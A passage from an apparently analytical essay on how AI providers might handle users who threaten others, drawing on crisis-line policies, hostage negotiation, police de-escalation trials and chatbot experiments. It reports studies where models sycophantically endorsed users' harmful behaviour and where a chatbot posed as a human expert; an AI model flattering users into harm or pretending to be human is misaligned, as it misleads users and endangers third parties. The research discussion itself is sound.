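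988 has little guidance for such a call. Its safety policy covers only suicide, and neither of the two compulsory questions is about hurting anyone else. The policy's rules for "third-party" conversations cover calls from people who are worried about somebody, not conversations with or about potential victims. Elsewhere, 988 Lifeline tells counsellors to contact emergency services only when harm "to self or others" is imminent or in progress and they can't agree on a less invasive plan with the caller. A counsellor who heard the threat against Derek would presumably adapt the steps for suicide.

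At Crisis Text Line, an American service that works by text message, clinical supervisors contact emergency services if they conclude that de-escalation isn't possible and that the texter is at imminent risk of either ending his life or harming someone else. This happens in less than 1% of conversations. The supervisors can't see where the texter is, so they give his phone number to a local 911 centre, which tries to find him. The only example the service has published of how it reaches this decision concerns suicide.

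British lines vary more. The *CLS Website Privacy Statement for Affiliate Branches* from Samaritans, the best known, lists terrorism or bomb warnings and court orders among the reasons for passing on information. One Samaritans branch also warns that it may report callers who threaten its volunteers or staff. Neither rule clearly covers a threat to beat up a colleague. Under its *Helpline confidentiality policy*, CALM, another helpline, will break confidentiality when a caller has seriously harmed someone and put that person's life in danger. It does so only where there is a serious risk of imminent death, so a planned punch would probably not be enough.

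The most useful rule for Derek's case comes from Nightlines, the student listening services. Nightline Association's *Risk of Imminent Harm Policy* counts physical assault as harm to others, so a punch would qualify. But the caller must show "a real intent" before a volunteer reports a threat to the police, and volunteers can hardly judge intent without letting the caller talk.

### What consent changes

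Trans Lifeline's strongest moral argument doesn't apply to the furious user. A caller who refuses an ambulance is risking his own life. Some people think he is entitled to do so and others think he is in no state to decide, but they are disagreeing about his authority over himself. The furious user has no such authority over Derek and can't agree to a beating on Derek's behalf, so his objection to a police visit can't settle whether the provider should ask for one.

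Some of 988's reasoning doesn't apply to a user who threatens someone else, either. The network justifies overriding a suicidal caller partly on the ground that he isn't thinking clearly. A provider doesn't need that justification to protect Derek. 988 also takes the call as a sign that the caller wants to live. The user who threatened Derek may have opened the chat to get help with his written warning, which wouldn't be evidence that he wants anyone to stop him.

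The practical case for talking first is stronger, because Derek benefits if it works. If the user drops the idea over the weekend, Derek is safe and nobody has sent armed officers to anyone's home. In Gould and colleagues' study, counsellors thought they had reduced the danger enough, without calling the emergency services, on about two in five imminent-risk calls. That is encouraging, but those callers were suicidal and had chosen to speak to a trained person, so it would be rash to expect the same rate from an AI assistant talking to an angry man.

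If the attempt fails, though, Derek gets hurt, and he had no say in whether to try it. A provider should therefore set a shorter limit on talking than a crisis line might for a suicidal caller, and give less weight to the user's assurances. The people Leigh and colleagues interviewed had learned to limit what they told counsellors to avoid an unwanted visit, and a user who means to attack Derek has at least as strong a reason to say he was joking.

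The date also matters, because 988 reserves involuntary intervention for harm that is very near, and on Friday evening the user is talking about Monday. Unless he said something more alarming, a counsellor using 988's definition would probably not call the risk imminent yet, and would have time to try other measures. Somebody could warn Derek, for example, which has no equivalent on a suicide line. That would also disclose what the user said, but it would not bring police to the user's door. It would work only if the provider could identify which Derek Pohl he meant.

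Fear of a report is still a problem when the danger is to someone else, because it may silence the user. A guarantee not to call, like Trans Lifeline's, might keep the user talking, but that would protect Derek only if the assistant changed the user's mind. A provider that had promised never to act could read a detailed plan and do nothing. That is a good reason for Trans Lifeline's exception, even though it must make some callers more guarded.

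A police visit is no less harmful to a user who threatened Derek than to one who threatened himself. That harm can be worth accepting if the visit prevents a serious assault. But if he was only venting, as most people who make threats are, the visit harms him without protecting Derek. This is the best argument for adopting 988's order of steps, with the report last.

988's checks on its own staff need the least adaptation because they don't depend on consent. A provider could require a senior reviewer to approve each report and a second person to assess afterwards whether a milder response would have worked. OpenAI refers few enough users to the police that it could review every case. Providers could also meet Leigh and colleagues' demand for openness by telling users plainly, before they confide anything, when staff may read a chat and when they may call the police. Some users would say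 less as a result, including a few who are dangerous, but the others would know beforehand that the police might come.

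## Hostage negotiation: calming people while the police wait outside

Police negotiators regularly talk to people who are threatening somebody else, so they are a closer match for the user who is furious with Derek than crisis lines, which hear mostly from people who are a danger to themselves. The New York police set up the first specialised negotiation unit in the early 1970s. Grubb (2021), in *Understanding the Communication Dynamics Inherent to Police Hostage and Crisis Negotiation*, traces the idea to several hostage-takings that police forces had handled badly, above all at the 1972 Munich Olympics. *Do Crisis Negotiators Practice What They Preach?* recounts how Harvey Schlossberg and Lieutenant Frank Bolz had officers talk to hostage-takers and barricaded people instead of gradually stepping up force. In the early 1990s the FBI decided that "hostage" negotiation was the wrong name,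 because most call-outs involved a person in crisis and no hostages. Police1's *Hostage negotiations* puts hostage-taking at under 20% of critical incidents.

### The stairway

The FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit developed the best-known method, the Behavioral Change Stairway Model. *Crisis (hostage) negotiation* (Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano, 2005) describes its five steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

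The negotiator starts with active listening, a set of techniques that show the man he has been understood. The negotiator gains empathy this way, which means understanding the man's situation, feelings and motives. Rapport follows when the two have a smooth, friendly connection and the man has begun to listen as well as talk. The negotiator then has influence, meaning the man will seriously consider a suggestion. The last step is a change of behaviour, such as putting down the gun or coming out. In a later version of the model, active listening continues throughout instead of being the first step.

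The order rests on the idea that a person in a rage can't weigh up options until the rage has eased. A negotiator talking to Derek's colleague would therefore find out about the written warning before saying "You'll lose your job", even though that is true and he may need to hear it.

Grubb lists seven active listening techniques. The examples here are invented for Derek's colleague.

| Technique | What the negotiator does | Example |
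|---|---|---|
| Emotion labelling | Names the feeling the speaker seems to have | "You sound humiliated." |
| Paraphrasing | Puts what he said into other words | "So as you see it, he slipped up and you got the warning." |
| Mirroring | Repeats his last or most important words as a question | "His own mistake?" |
| Minimal encouragers | Uses a word or sound that keeps him talking | "Go on." |
| Silences and pauses | Leaves a gap for him to fill, or pauses to stress a point | Asks "And then?" and waits. |
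| "I" messages | Describes the negotiator's own reaction, so that he doesn't feel accused | "I feel worried when you talk about Monday, because someone could get badly hurt." |
| Open-ended questions | Asks something he can't answer with yes or no | "What happened when they gave you the warning?" |

Two of these techniques work poorly in a chat with an assistant. Silence on the phone pressures a person to speak, but an assistant that sends nothing looks broken. An "I" message reports a feeling such as worry, and it is doubtful whether an assistant has such feelings.

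### A worked exchange

The following eight-message exchange is invented. A man enraged at his former partner, Leah, writes to an assistant: "Leah's moved her new boyfriend in with my kids. I'm going to make her pay." He has named a target but not a method or a time, and many people who write something like this are thinking of hiring a lawyer.

The assistant replies, "You sound furious, and hurt about the kids too." This is emotion labelling, and it validates his anger without endorsing the view that Leah has wronged him.

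"Eleven years, and now he's sitting in my chair," the man writes. The assistant mirrors him: "In your chair?"

He answers, "I can see him in it from the road. I've parked there two nights running." The assistant hadn't asked about danger, but his reply shows that he knows where Leah is and has been watching the house. Threat assessors look for this kind of approach to a target.

The assistant now paraphrases what the man has said and adds an open-ended question: "So you've spent two nights outside, watching someone else live your life. What have you been thinking of doing?" This question is more likely than anything else the assistant writes to get him to reveal a means or a time. His reply includes both: "Friday, when the kids are at my mum's. I've got petrol in the garage."

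In the eighth message the assistant tries to influence him: "You picked a night when the kids would be safe. If you do this, they lose both of you. Who could come and take the petrol away tonight?" In the first two sentences, it uses his own reasoning to challenge him. Negotiators' training has tended to discourage challenges, but Grubb describes a 2019 study by Sikveland and colleagues in which challenges to suicidal people often helped if they built on what the person had already said. Arguments from outside gave people something to refute. In the last sentence, the assistant uses an open question to request a change of behaviour.

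After the first message, the provider's staff would have had little information to act on. After the seventh, they have a target, a means, a day, and two nights of surveillance, which make a strong case for calling the police. The listening techniques have not yet calmed the man, but they have turned an ambiguous threat into a specific one. The assistant has also moved up the stairway faster than a negotiator would. A real man might have stopped replying, or written that he was joking, well before he mentioned the petrol.

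### How good is the evidence?

Police1 gives containment and negotiation a 95% success rate at ending hostage crises without fatalities. That rate doesn't measure how much the talking contributed. Commanders decide when to negotiate and when to storm a building, and they are more likely to storm it if someone has started killing hostages or talks have already collapsed. Force is therefore used in the worst cases, which makes its results look worse. Some of the people who came out after negotiating would have come out anyway after a few hours, and armed officers surrounded the building in the successful cases too.

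McGowan's *Context, Containment and Conversation Model* uses the files of New York's negotiation team to compare incidents that ended violently with those that did not. This comparison can identify circumstances that make violence more likely, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had negotiated, because the team handled all of the incidents.

In a 2008 study of recorded negotiations that Grubb reviews, Taylor and Thomas found that negotiators and subjects matched each other's language style more closely when the negotiation succeeded. But Rogan reported in 2011 that matching was higher overall in cases that ended in suicide than in those that ended in surrender, perhaps because negotiators try harder to connect with someone they expect to die. In both studies, matching was less stable when the negotiation ended badly. Steady conversation may calm people, but it may also be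 easier to have with people who are already calmer.

Role play gives researchers more control. Vecchi and colleagues call it vital for training negotiators and assessing their skills. An examiner can check whether a trainee labels emotions and paraphrases under pressure, but the other person is only pretending to be desperate, so a good score is evidence that the trainee has learned the techniques, not that the techniques work.

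Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands asked 94 volunteers to imagine standing at the edge of a bridge and thinking of suicide while a negotiator following a script sent them text messages. In one version, the negotiator immediately asked them to come back over the fence. In the other, the negotiator worked through empathy, rapport and trust before asking. 55% agreed when the request came at the end, compared with 32% when it came at the start. An early request that failed did not seem to damage the relationship. CREST's *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models* describes the experiment, and *Theory in practice* (2024) gives the number of volunteers.

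This study is the closest of these to an assistant's position, because the negotiator was a series of prewritten texts. But the volunteers were in no danger, had nothing to lose by agreeing, and were playing suicidal people, not someone who wanted to hurt an ex-partner. With those reservations, the result supports the order of the stairway and suggests that an assistant needn't complete every step before asking for something protective. It could ask the man to get rid of the petrol as soon as he mentions it, and ask again later if he refuses. Many negotiators do something similar. The researchers surveyed 84 negotiators in 14 countries, and 78% had seen someone change course before the negotiator had completed all the steps.

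A negotiation can also fail after a long conversation. In 2007 Grant Sattaur, who was 20, killed himself after talking with a Californian negotiator for two hours. *Achieving influence through negotiation* analyses the last four minutes and concludes that by then the negotiator was no longer using recognised procedures effectively. The analysts knew how the call had ended, which may have made mistakes easier to see.

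### Training police to de-escalate

The best experimental evidence comes from ordinary patrol officers. However, *Does De‐Escalation Training Work?* (Engel, McManus and Herold, 2020) reviewed 64 evaluations of de-escalation training, mostly from nursing and psychiatry, and none involved police. Almost all had designs of questionable quality.

Engel and other colleagues then ran a randomised trial of a course called Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) with the police in Louisville, Kentucky, and published the results in 2022. The department expected to train everybody, so the researchers randomised the order in which divisions took the course. They compared trained divisions with those still waiting, until the whole force had finished. CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, a US Justice Department summary,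 records that the trial covered nine patrol divisions from January 2018 to April 2020. After the training, incidents in which officers used force fell by 28%. Injuries fell by 26% among citizens and 36% among officers. According to NCJA, an American criminal justice association, these reductions exceeded any change in arrests, so fewer arrests alone did not explain them.

Further trials have had mixed results. *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) found eight studies rigorous enough to judge whether training changed what officers did on duty.

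| Police force | Course | Use of force | Injuries to the public | Injuries to officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | ICAT | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Indianapolis | ICAT, shortened | −20% | −25% | No clear effect |
| Camden County | ICAT | −40% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chicago | Situational Decision-making | −23% | Not measured | −48% |
| Tempe | PATROL | No clear effect overall | −58% | No clear effect |
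| Fayetteville and Tucson | Tact, Tactics, and Trust | No clear effect | Not measured | Not measured |
| Virginia Beach | Basic Skills of Influence | No clear effect | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cincinnati | Local course based on ICAT | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The Camden reduction is the least reliable, because it comes from comparing the whole department with 36 others in New Jersey, and an analysis of individual officers found no significant effect on serious force. Chicago's count of officer injuries includes any that led to time off work, even if they didn't happen during a struggle. Still, two randomised trials of ICAT in different cities found similar reductions in force and in injuries to the public, which is good evidence that the course works.

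It is less clear which parts of the course work. ICAT teaches tactics and decision-making along with communication. Indianapolis cut it to eight hours and dropped the practice scenarios, and police use of force still fell. Some of the improvement probably came from officers learning to restrain themselves, which doesn't carry over to an assistant because it can't use physical force. None of the eight studies measured whether a furious man became less dangerous to a third person such as Derek or Leah. The clearest implication for a provider is that a report may do less harm where the responding officers have had effective training.

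Police may still use force after trying to de-escalate. Engel and Cherkauskas cite a study of more than 1,300 use-of-force reports from Oklahoma City, in which supervisors recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90% of incidents. The reports cover only encounters in which officers used force, so they can't show how often de-escalation fails, but they do show that officers often use both de-escalation and force in the same encounter.

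### What the negotiator has and the assistant lacks

A negotiator usually talks to someone who can't leave. The police know where he is, have closed off the building, and can keep other people away. English negotiators told Grubb that they use time as a tactic, which they call "playing it long". That makes sense when the man is surrounded and growing tired. Derek's colleague is free to leave. An hour of conversation may calm him, but he can get into his car at any time, and the assistant and the provider may not know where he is.

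*Contrasting Dynamics of Crisis Negotiations* (Dolnik, 2003) reproduces an FBI list of conditions that make a hostage incident negotiable. One is that the negotiator can deal with the person who makes the decisions, and an assistant talking to a lone user easily meets it. Another is a reliable means of communication, which an assistant may lack because the user can close the window or the provider can ban him for making threats. A police commander would be unlikely to cut off a hostage-taker's telephone for that reason.

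Negotiators also work in teams. One talks while a second listens and advises, and a commander and a tactical unit support them. In *Negotiation Under Extreme Pressure*, New York negotiators describe stopping to brainstorm when talks go badly and usually deciding to return to the basics. A provider's reviewer could advise an assistant in a similar way, but would need to be careful. Grubb reports research by Stokoe and Sikveland in which the second negotiator's suggestions sometimes helped and sometimes disrupted the conversation. They found that giving the first negotiator words to pass on was riskier than giving advice.

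A negotiator can offer things and has force in reserve. Sending in cigarettes early on shows the subject that talking gets results, and he knows that armed officers may come in if talking fails. An assistant has nothing comparable to trade. The difference in power may also affect which phrases work. Grubb cites a thesis in which Rubin found that softening questions, such as "It's hard when they aren't there, isn't it?", helped when both sides saw the negotiator as more powerful. They worked less well when the subject thought he was in charge, and a user who can end the chat with one click probably thinks so too.

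Hostage negotiation is therefore poor support for talking to angry users instead of reporting them. The negotiator doesn't have to decide whether to involve the police, because they are already outside. It does support doing both. Once the man has mentioned petrol and Friday, the provider could call the police while the assistant keeps him talking and presses him to give up the petrol. But Derek's colleague has said only that he will smash Derek's face in on Monday, and the provider still has to decide whether that threat is serious, which somebody else has generally done before a negotiator arrives.

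A man under siege knows that the police are there, but a user who has been reported may believe he is having a private conversation while officers are on their way to his house. This difference is awkward even when the report is clearly right.

### Is building rapport a form of manipulation?

In the five-step stairway model, the negotiator listens to build rapport, then uses that rapport to change what the man does. If the man later learned that his only sympathetic listener had been following these steps, he could reasonably feel used.

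Some techniques are harder to defend than listening because they work by getting around the hostage-taker's judgment. Grubb describes two that Slatkin recommends to negotiators. One creates an "illusion of choice" by asking, for example, whether he wants to come out now or in five minutes. The other, the "yes set", starts with several easy questions to get him used to saying yes, so that he will say it again when asked to release a hostage.

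A negotiator has two good reasons for being less than fully candid with a hostage-taker during a siege. The man knows he is talking to the police and knows what they want, and the hostages' lives matter more than his interest in candor. The first reason fails for an AI assistant, because someone who opens a chat to let off steam has no reason to think the assistant is trying to steer him. The second applies to Leah once her former partner has petrol and has set a date. It is much weaker for the many furious users who were never going to hurt anyone, and an assistant has to decide how to talk to a user before it knows whether he is dangerous.

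An assistant could sensibly limit itself to techniques that still work when the user knows about them. "You sound furious" qualifies, because he can agree or correct it. So does an honest explanation, such as "I'm asking about Friday because Leah could be killed." A false choice doesn't, because it stops working once he notices it. The limit would also rule out saying that the assistant is frightened for him, unless there were some reason to think this true. It need not make de-escalation much less effective, since the English negotiators in Grubb's research mentioned honesty more often than almost any other strategy.

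Honesty is hardest once the provider has called the police. Telling the man could make him set out for Leah's house early, so the assistant would be justified in not mentioning the call. If he asks directly, it could decline to answer. Denying it would be a lie, and if he found out, he would have good reason never to confide in an assistant again.

### Anger that is justified

Derek's colleague may be right to be angry. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) argues that whether anger is fitting is a separate question from whether it does any good. Unlike disappointment, anger presents something as morally wrong, not merely unwelcome. It is apt if the wrong happened, the angry person knows of it and is angry because of it, and the anger is proportionate.

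Suppose an unfaithful lover says, "Don't get angry, it will only make me cheat more." The prediction may be accurate, but Srinivasan points out that the remark adds a second wrong to the first. It treats the anger as a source of trouble and ignores the cheating that caused it. An assistant could do the same to a man who took the blame for Derek's mistake.

Srinivasan is mainly concerned with victims of systematic injustice, whose anger often brings them further harm. In a 1965 debate at Cambridge, the conservative editor William F. Buckley warned the writer James Baldwin that Black anger would meet with white violence. Such victims must choose between responding fittingly to an injustice and improving their situation. Srinivasan calls this predicament "affective injustice", and suspects that advice to calm down is often an attempt at social control. An assistant that tried to calm every angry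 user would be giving that advice to an enormous number of people, including some who came to it because of racism at work or an abusive landlord.

However, Srinivasan does not extend her defence of anger to violence. Critics of anger usually argue that it backfires, whereas wrongful violence breaks a moral prohibition whatever its results. Srinivasan even accepts that if someone cannot be angry without being violent, telling him not to be violent amounts to telling him not to be angry. An assistant can therefore try to talk the user out of hitting Derek without dismissing his complaint. Leah's former partner has a weaker claim to justified anger, because ending a relationship is not in itself a moral wrong, however much it hurts.

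Active listening partly answers the objection. Srinivasan describes anger as a call for other people to recognise a wrong, and a good paraphrase shows that someone has at least heard it. But negotiators also let people vent to release emotion, and a man can tell when a listener is only waiting for him to finish. The assistant has heard only one side, so it can't declare Derek guilty, but it can say that taking the blame for someone else's mistake is unfair, if that is what happened, and offer to help the man answer the written warning. If he had complained about Derek without threatening him, the assistant would have had no reason to calm him down.

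## Experiments on chatbots and angry people

The record of hostage negotiation is weak evidence that an assistant can calm anyone. Researchers have tested this more directly, mostly by asking people how angry they feel before and after a chat, or what they intend to do about a quarrel. Some have assessed only what the assistant writes. Derek's safety depends on what his colleague does on Monday, which is much harder to measure.

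### Calming down or letting off steam

People often tell a furious friend to hit a cushion or go for a run. Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, checked that advice against 154 studies with 10,189 participants. They separated activities that lower physical arousal, such as heart rate and muscle tension, from those that raise it. The calming activities included deep breathing, muscle relaxation, mindfulness, meditation and slow yoga. The arousing ones included jogging, cycling, yelling, and punching or kicking things.

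They expressed each result as Hedges's g, the difference an activity made, measured in standard deviations. A negative g means less anger and aggression. A g of −0.63 means that the average person who had done a calming activity would be less angry than about 74% of those who hadn't, if the scores follow a bell curve.

| Activity | Hedges's g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calming, all studies | −0.63 | −0.82 to −0.43 |
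| Calming, led by a digital device | −0.40 | −0.50 to −0.30 |
| Calming, participants who had been provoked | −0.22 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Calming, anger rated by someone else | −0.10 | −0.44 to 0.24 |
| Arousing, all studies | −0.02 | −0.13 to 0.09 |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | −0.30 to 0.03 |
| Jogging | +0.71 | 0.07 to 1.42 |

Calming activities reduced anger, while arousing ones had no effect on average, although ball games lowered anger and jogging raised it. An assistant therefore has no good reason to suggest a run to Derek's colleague. It could guide him through a breathing exercise instead, and the result for digital devices suggests that a human instructor isn't essential.

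Among participants whom researchers had provoked, often with an insulting comment on an essay, the effect shrank to −0.22 and was not statistically significant. Kjærvik and Bushman write that calming worked "even when participants were provoked", which is more than their numbers support. The effect also nearly vanished when somebody other than the participant rated the anger. Outsiders may miss changes in how a person feels, or people who have just finished a relaxation course may say they are calmer because they think they should be.

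Most of these programmes were also much longer than a chat. The calming ones averaged more than 13 sessions of over an hour and a half each. But the number of sessions made no clear difference to the result, so it may not matter much that a single conversation is short.

Kjærvik and Bushman start from a 1962 theory by the psychologists Schachter and Singer that an emotion consists of bodily arousal and the meaning a person gives to it, so changing either should reduce anger. In the studies, calming activities that also worked on people's thinking had about twice the effect of those that worked only on the body (−0.73 against −0.34). That suits an assistant, which can discuss what Derek did but can't tell whether the user is taking slow breaths.

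### Venting to a chatbot

Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *AI as your ally*, reported that venting to a chatbot reduces anger. Their 150 participants each did two sessions a week apart, one with a chatbot and one with a journal, and half started with the chatbot. According to SMU, the researchers' university in Singapore, participants recalled a frustrating experience with another person, then either chatted about it for ten minutes with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, or typed their thoughts into a Word document. Anger, frustration and fear were lower after the chatbot session.

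This appears to contradict the finding that letting off steam doesn't help because the two studies use "venting" to mean different things. Kjærvik and Bushman describe physical venting, such as yelling or hitting a bag, while Hu and colleagues' participants typed to a chatbot that replied.

The studies also made different comparisons. Kjærvik and Bushman asked whether people who vent end up less angry than people who don't, whereas everyone in the Singapore experiment vented and only the chatbot's replies differed between sessions. The result is therefore evidence that getting a reply is better than writing without one. That could hold even if venting alone does nothing, because the replies may have soothed participants or suggested another way to see the quarrel, which is roughly what Kjærvik and Bushman recommend.

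Neither study establishes how long an assistant should let Derek's colleague talk about the insult. He needs to say enough for the assistant to learn what happened and what he plans to do. But if each reply only invites him to describe the insult again, he could stay as angry as he was at the start. Ten minutes with a chatbot is too short to show whether that happens.

Participants did not feel significantly more supported or less lonely after the chatbot than after the journal. In a later experiment, Hu, Ho and colleagues assigned 279 people to vent either to an AI or to what they believed was a human (*Emotional support through AI*, 2026). A chatbot wrote the replies in both groups, with light edits to make the "human" ones convincing. Both groups reported less stress and loneliness and more support after venting, to a similar degree. The two results on support are compatible because the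 earlier experiment compared the chatbot with a journal, while the later one compared how people felt before and after venting. The later experiment had no group that didn't vent, so some of the improvement could have come from the short time that passed.

### Acknowledging the anger

The experiment closest to the case of Derek's colleague was about anger at work. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2026) asked 1,208 employed Americans to describe, in at least 80 words, a recent incident that had made them angry, and to rate their anger from 1 to 7. Each participant then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and rated their anger again.

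The chatbot used reappraisal in every group, helping participants reinterpret what had happened. Its instructions gave the example of a colleague whose behaviour might come from personal problems. For half the participants, it also used validation, naming their emotion and treating it as legitimate. Some participants knew that they were talking to an AI. Li and Shih told the others that they were talking to "Emily Carter", a human expert with an invented LinkedIn profile, and had the chatbot pause before replying and make occasional typing errors.

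| Average fall in anger, in points | Reappraisal only | Reappraisal with validation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant told it was an AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Participant told it was a human expert | 1.24 | 1.49 |

Across all the groups, anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10. UCLA Anderson Review credits the largest drop to "a human being", but GPT-4o wrote every reply. The groups differed only in what participants believed, and anger fell about 0.3 of a point more among those who thought a human named Emily Carter was replying. Hu and colleagues' 2026 experiment found no such advantage for a supposed human, but it measured other feelings and had under a quarter as many participants, so it could easily have missed a difference of that size. Li and Shih also removed 87 people who had not believed Emily Carter was human, which may have left that group with more trusting participants.

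For an assistant that admits it is an AI, validation added about a quarter of a point (1.18 against 0.92), or just under a fifth of a standard deviation. That gain is small, but validation takes little effort to add. The whole fall of 1.21 points is harder to interpret, because Li and Shih had no group that waited or did something else. People who have just relived an insult may calm down anyway, and those who have spent half an hour with an "expert in emotion regulation" may feel they should report progress. Even after that fall, the average participant was still slightly above the middle of the scale.

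An assistant shouldn't copy the validating instructions unchanged. They required the chatbot to say that it shared the participant's feelings, and one model reply mentioned times it had "felt the same way". This breaks the rule that an assistant should use only techniques that still work when the user knows about them. Li and Shih did not test plain acknowledgement, such as "You sound humiliated", separately from these invented feelings, so acknowledgement alone might not produce the same gain.

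Earlier research gave another reason not to make a chatbot seem too human. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic et al., 2022) combined records from a telecommunications company with four experiments on customer service. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied when the chatbot had humanlike features such as a name and a face, and they thought worse of the company. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way. The researchers argued that a humanlike bot raises hopes that it can solve the problem, and that angry customers take the disappointment badly.

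Those bots were much less capable than today's assistants, and the customers were angry with the company that ran them, so the finding is mostly of historical interest here. The part about raised hopes still seems relevant. If an assistant tells Derek's colleague "I'm here for you" and then can't help with the written warning, he may be angrier than if it had promised nothing.

### Simulated users who stay angry

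Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about their feelings, and probably few were as hard to calm as a man who has sworn to smash somebody's face in. Sun, Xu and Li (2026) looked at more stubborn users in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, but simulated them with AI models.

Nonviolent Communication is a method for handling conflict that separates what happened from judgments about it, then focuses on feelings, needs and requests. Sun and colleagues turned it into a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. They instructed the assistant to stick to observable facts, avoid guessing at other people's motives, and acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame. It was not to encourage humiliation or push the user into a confrontation. The assistant had to offer options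 rather than orders, and ask clarifying questions before giving advice if important details were missing.

Three small open models played the assistant, each with this prompt and with a standard one. Three models played users in everyday disputes at work, at home or with neighbours. Llama 3.1 was in both groups. Each pairing had 500 five-turn conversations under each prompt. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then scored how the user had changed in each conversation, from −2 for a clear turn towards hostility to +2 for cooperation or regained self-control. Scores below zero counted as escalation.

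| Share of conversations that escalated, standard prompt → Nonviolent Communication prompt | Llama 3.1 as assistant | Qwen3-VL as assistant | Mistral 7B as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resistance user | 5.4% → 2.8% | 3.6% → 1.2% | 3.8% → 1.4% |
| Medium-resistance user | 26.0% → 20.0% | 34.6% → 31.0% | 18.4% → 17.6% |
| High-resistance user | 64.4% → 56.4% | 70.0% → 62.0% | 83.8% → 76.4% |

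The prompt reduced escalation in all nine pairings, though in one by less than a percentage point. With the most resistant user, most conversations still got worse. For Llama, escalation fell by eight points, but the share of conversations in which the user calmed down rose by only about two. The other six points came from conversations in which the user repeated the same grievances instead. Even when the prompt doesn't calm a furious user, keeping him from getting angrier has some value, particularly if it gives a reviewer more time.

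The resistance levels are also less meaningful than their names suggest. Sun and colleagues gave all the simulated users the same kind of instructions. They had noticed that larger models held on to their opening grievance more firmly, so they used a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the easy user and one with 8 billion as the hard one. "High resistance" therefore describes how one model behaves when it plays an angry person, and nobody has checked whether real angry people behave that way.

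Because the judge was also a model, Sun and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rated more conversations as escalated than the first judge had, but the new prompt still did better with the most resistant user, with Llama's escalation rate falling from 75.6% to 66.6%. The agreement on direction makes the result more credible, although both judges could make the same mistakes.

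An example in the paper gives some reason for doubt, because a human reader might see little difference between two conversations that get very different scores. In both, a manager is fuming at an employee who missed a deadline. Under the standard prompt, the assistant acknowledges the frustration and suggests questions to ask. The manager finds this too scripted, but ends up wanting to talk openly without seeming to attack the employee, and worries that the employee won't take it seriously. Under the new prompt, the manager plans a calm meeting and has the same worry. Sun and colleagues describe the first conversation as stagnant, and elsewhere score it as an escalation. The second gets the highest mark for de-escalation.

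Parts of the prompt would be wrong for Derek's colleague. The instruction not to frame people as right or wrong would stop the assistant from agreeing that taking the blame for someone else's mistake is unfair. The instruction to avoid saying what a user "must" do is sensible when a manager is deciding how to run a meeting, but an assistant talking to a man who has threatened to beat up a colleague should tell him plainly not to.

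### When the assistant takes the user's side

An assistant can also go wrong by agreeing too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

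They also gave the models more than 6,000 statements about harmful behaviour, such as deceiving someone or damaging a relationship. In replies that took a clear position, the models endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time. Only about a fifth of a typical model's replies took a clear position, so roughly one reply in ten openly endorsed the behaviour. Many of the others may have endorsed it implicitly, by answering without objecting to it.

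Two experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either backed them or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one group and as the opposite in the other.

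Participants who got agreement felt 62% more in the right in the imagined quarrels and 25% more in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, do something to improve matters or change their own behaviour, by 28% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published an enlarged version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and found that a single exchange could produce these effects.

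The second group's chatbot told people that they had behaved unacceptably rather than staying neutral, so part of the gap may have come from its disapproval making them more apologetic. An assistant that neither flatters nor scolds would probably produce results somewhere in between. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately chose fairly minor quarrels. They did not ask about revenge or violence, and people who are less willing to apologise aren't necessarily more willing to use violence.

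The results still help to separate validation from endorsement. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a machine-like style and the style of a close friend. The friendlier style didn't change how participants judged the quarrel, but being told they were right did. The Decoder reports that in the *Science* version, this effect remained even when participants were told that an AI had written the reply. So an assistant can probably be warm to Derek's colleague without making matters worse, as long as it doesn't approve of his plan. Three invented exchanges illustrate the difference between warmth and approval.

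| The user writes | Validation | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| "Derek got me written up for his own mistake." | "Getting blamed for someone else's mistake would make most people angry." | "Derek set you up. He's a snake." |
| "I'm going to smash his face in." | "You're angry enough to want to hurt him. Don't do it." | "Honestly, he has it coming." |
| "Maybe I'm overreacting." | "What makes you think that?" | "You're not. You have every right." |

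The last exchange is the easiest to get wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model can flatter a user even while contradicting him. If the user writes on Sunday that he may be overreacting, his doubts are protecting Derek, and a friendly assistant could talk him out of them by reassuring him.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. They suggest this is one reason its users became less willing to make amends. Under Li and Shih's reappraisal instructions, the chatbot instead offered reasons for the colleague's behaviour. An assistant could ask whether Derek knows that his mistake led to the warning, which raises his point of view without excusing him.

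Li and Shih asked how angry participants felt but not what they planned to do to the colleague. Cheng and colleagues asked about plans, but no study has yet measured both. A man who hears that he is completely right might well feel better, but he might also feel surer about what he plans to do on Monday. The assistant should therefore ask again what he intends to do, even if he sounds calmer.

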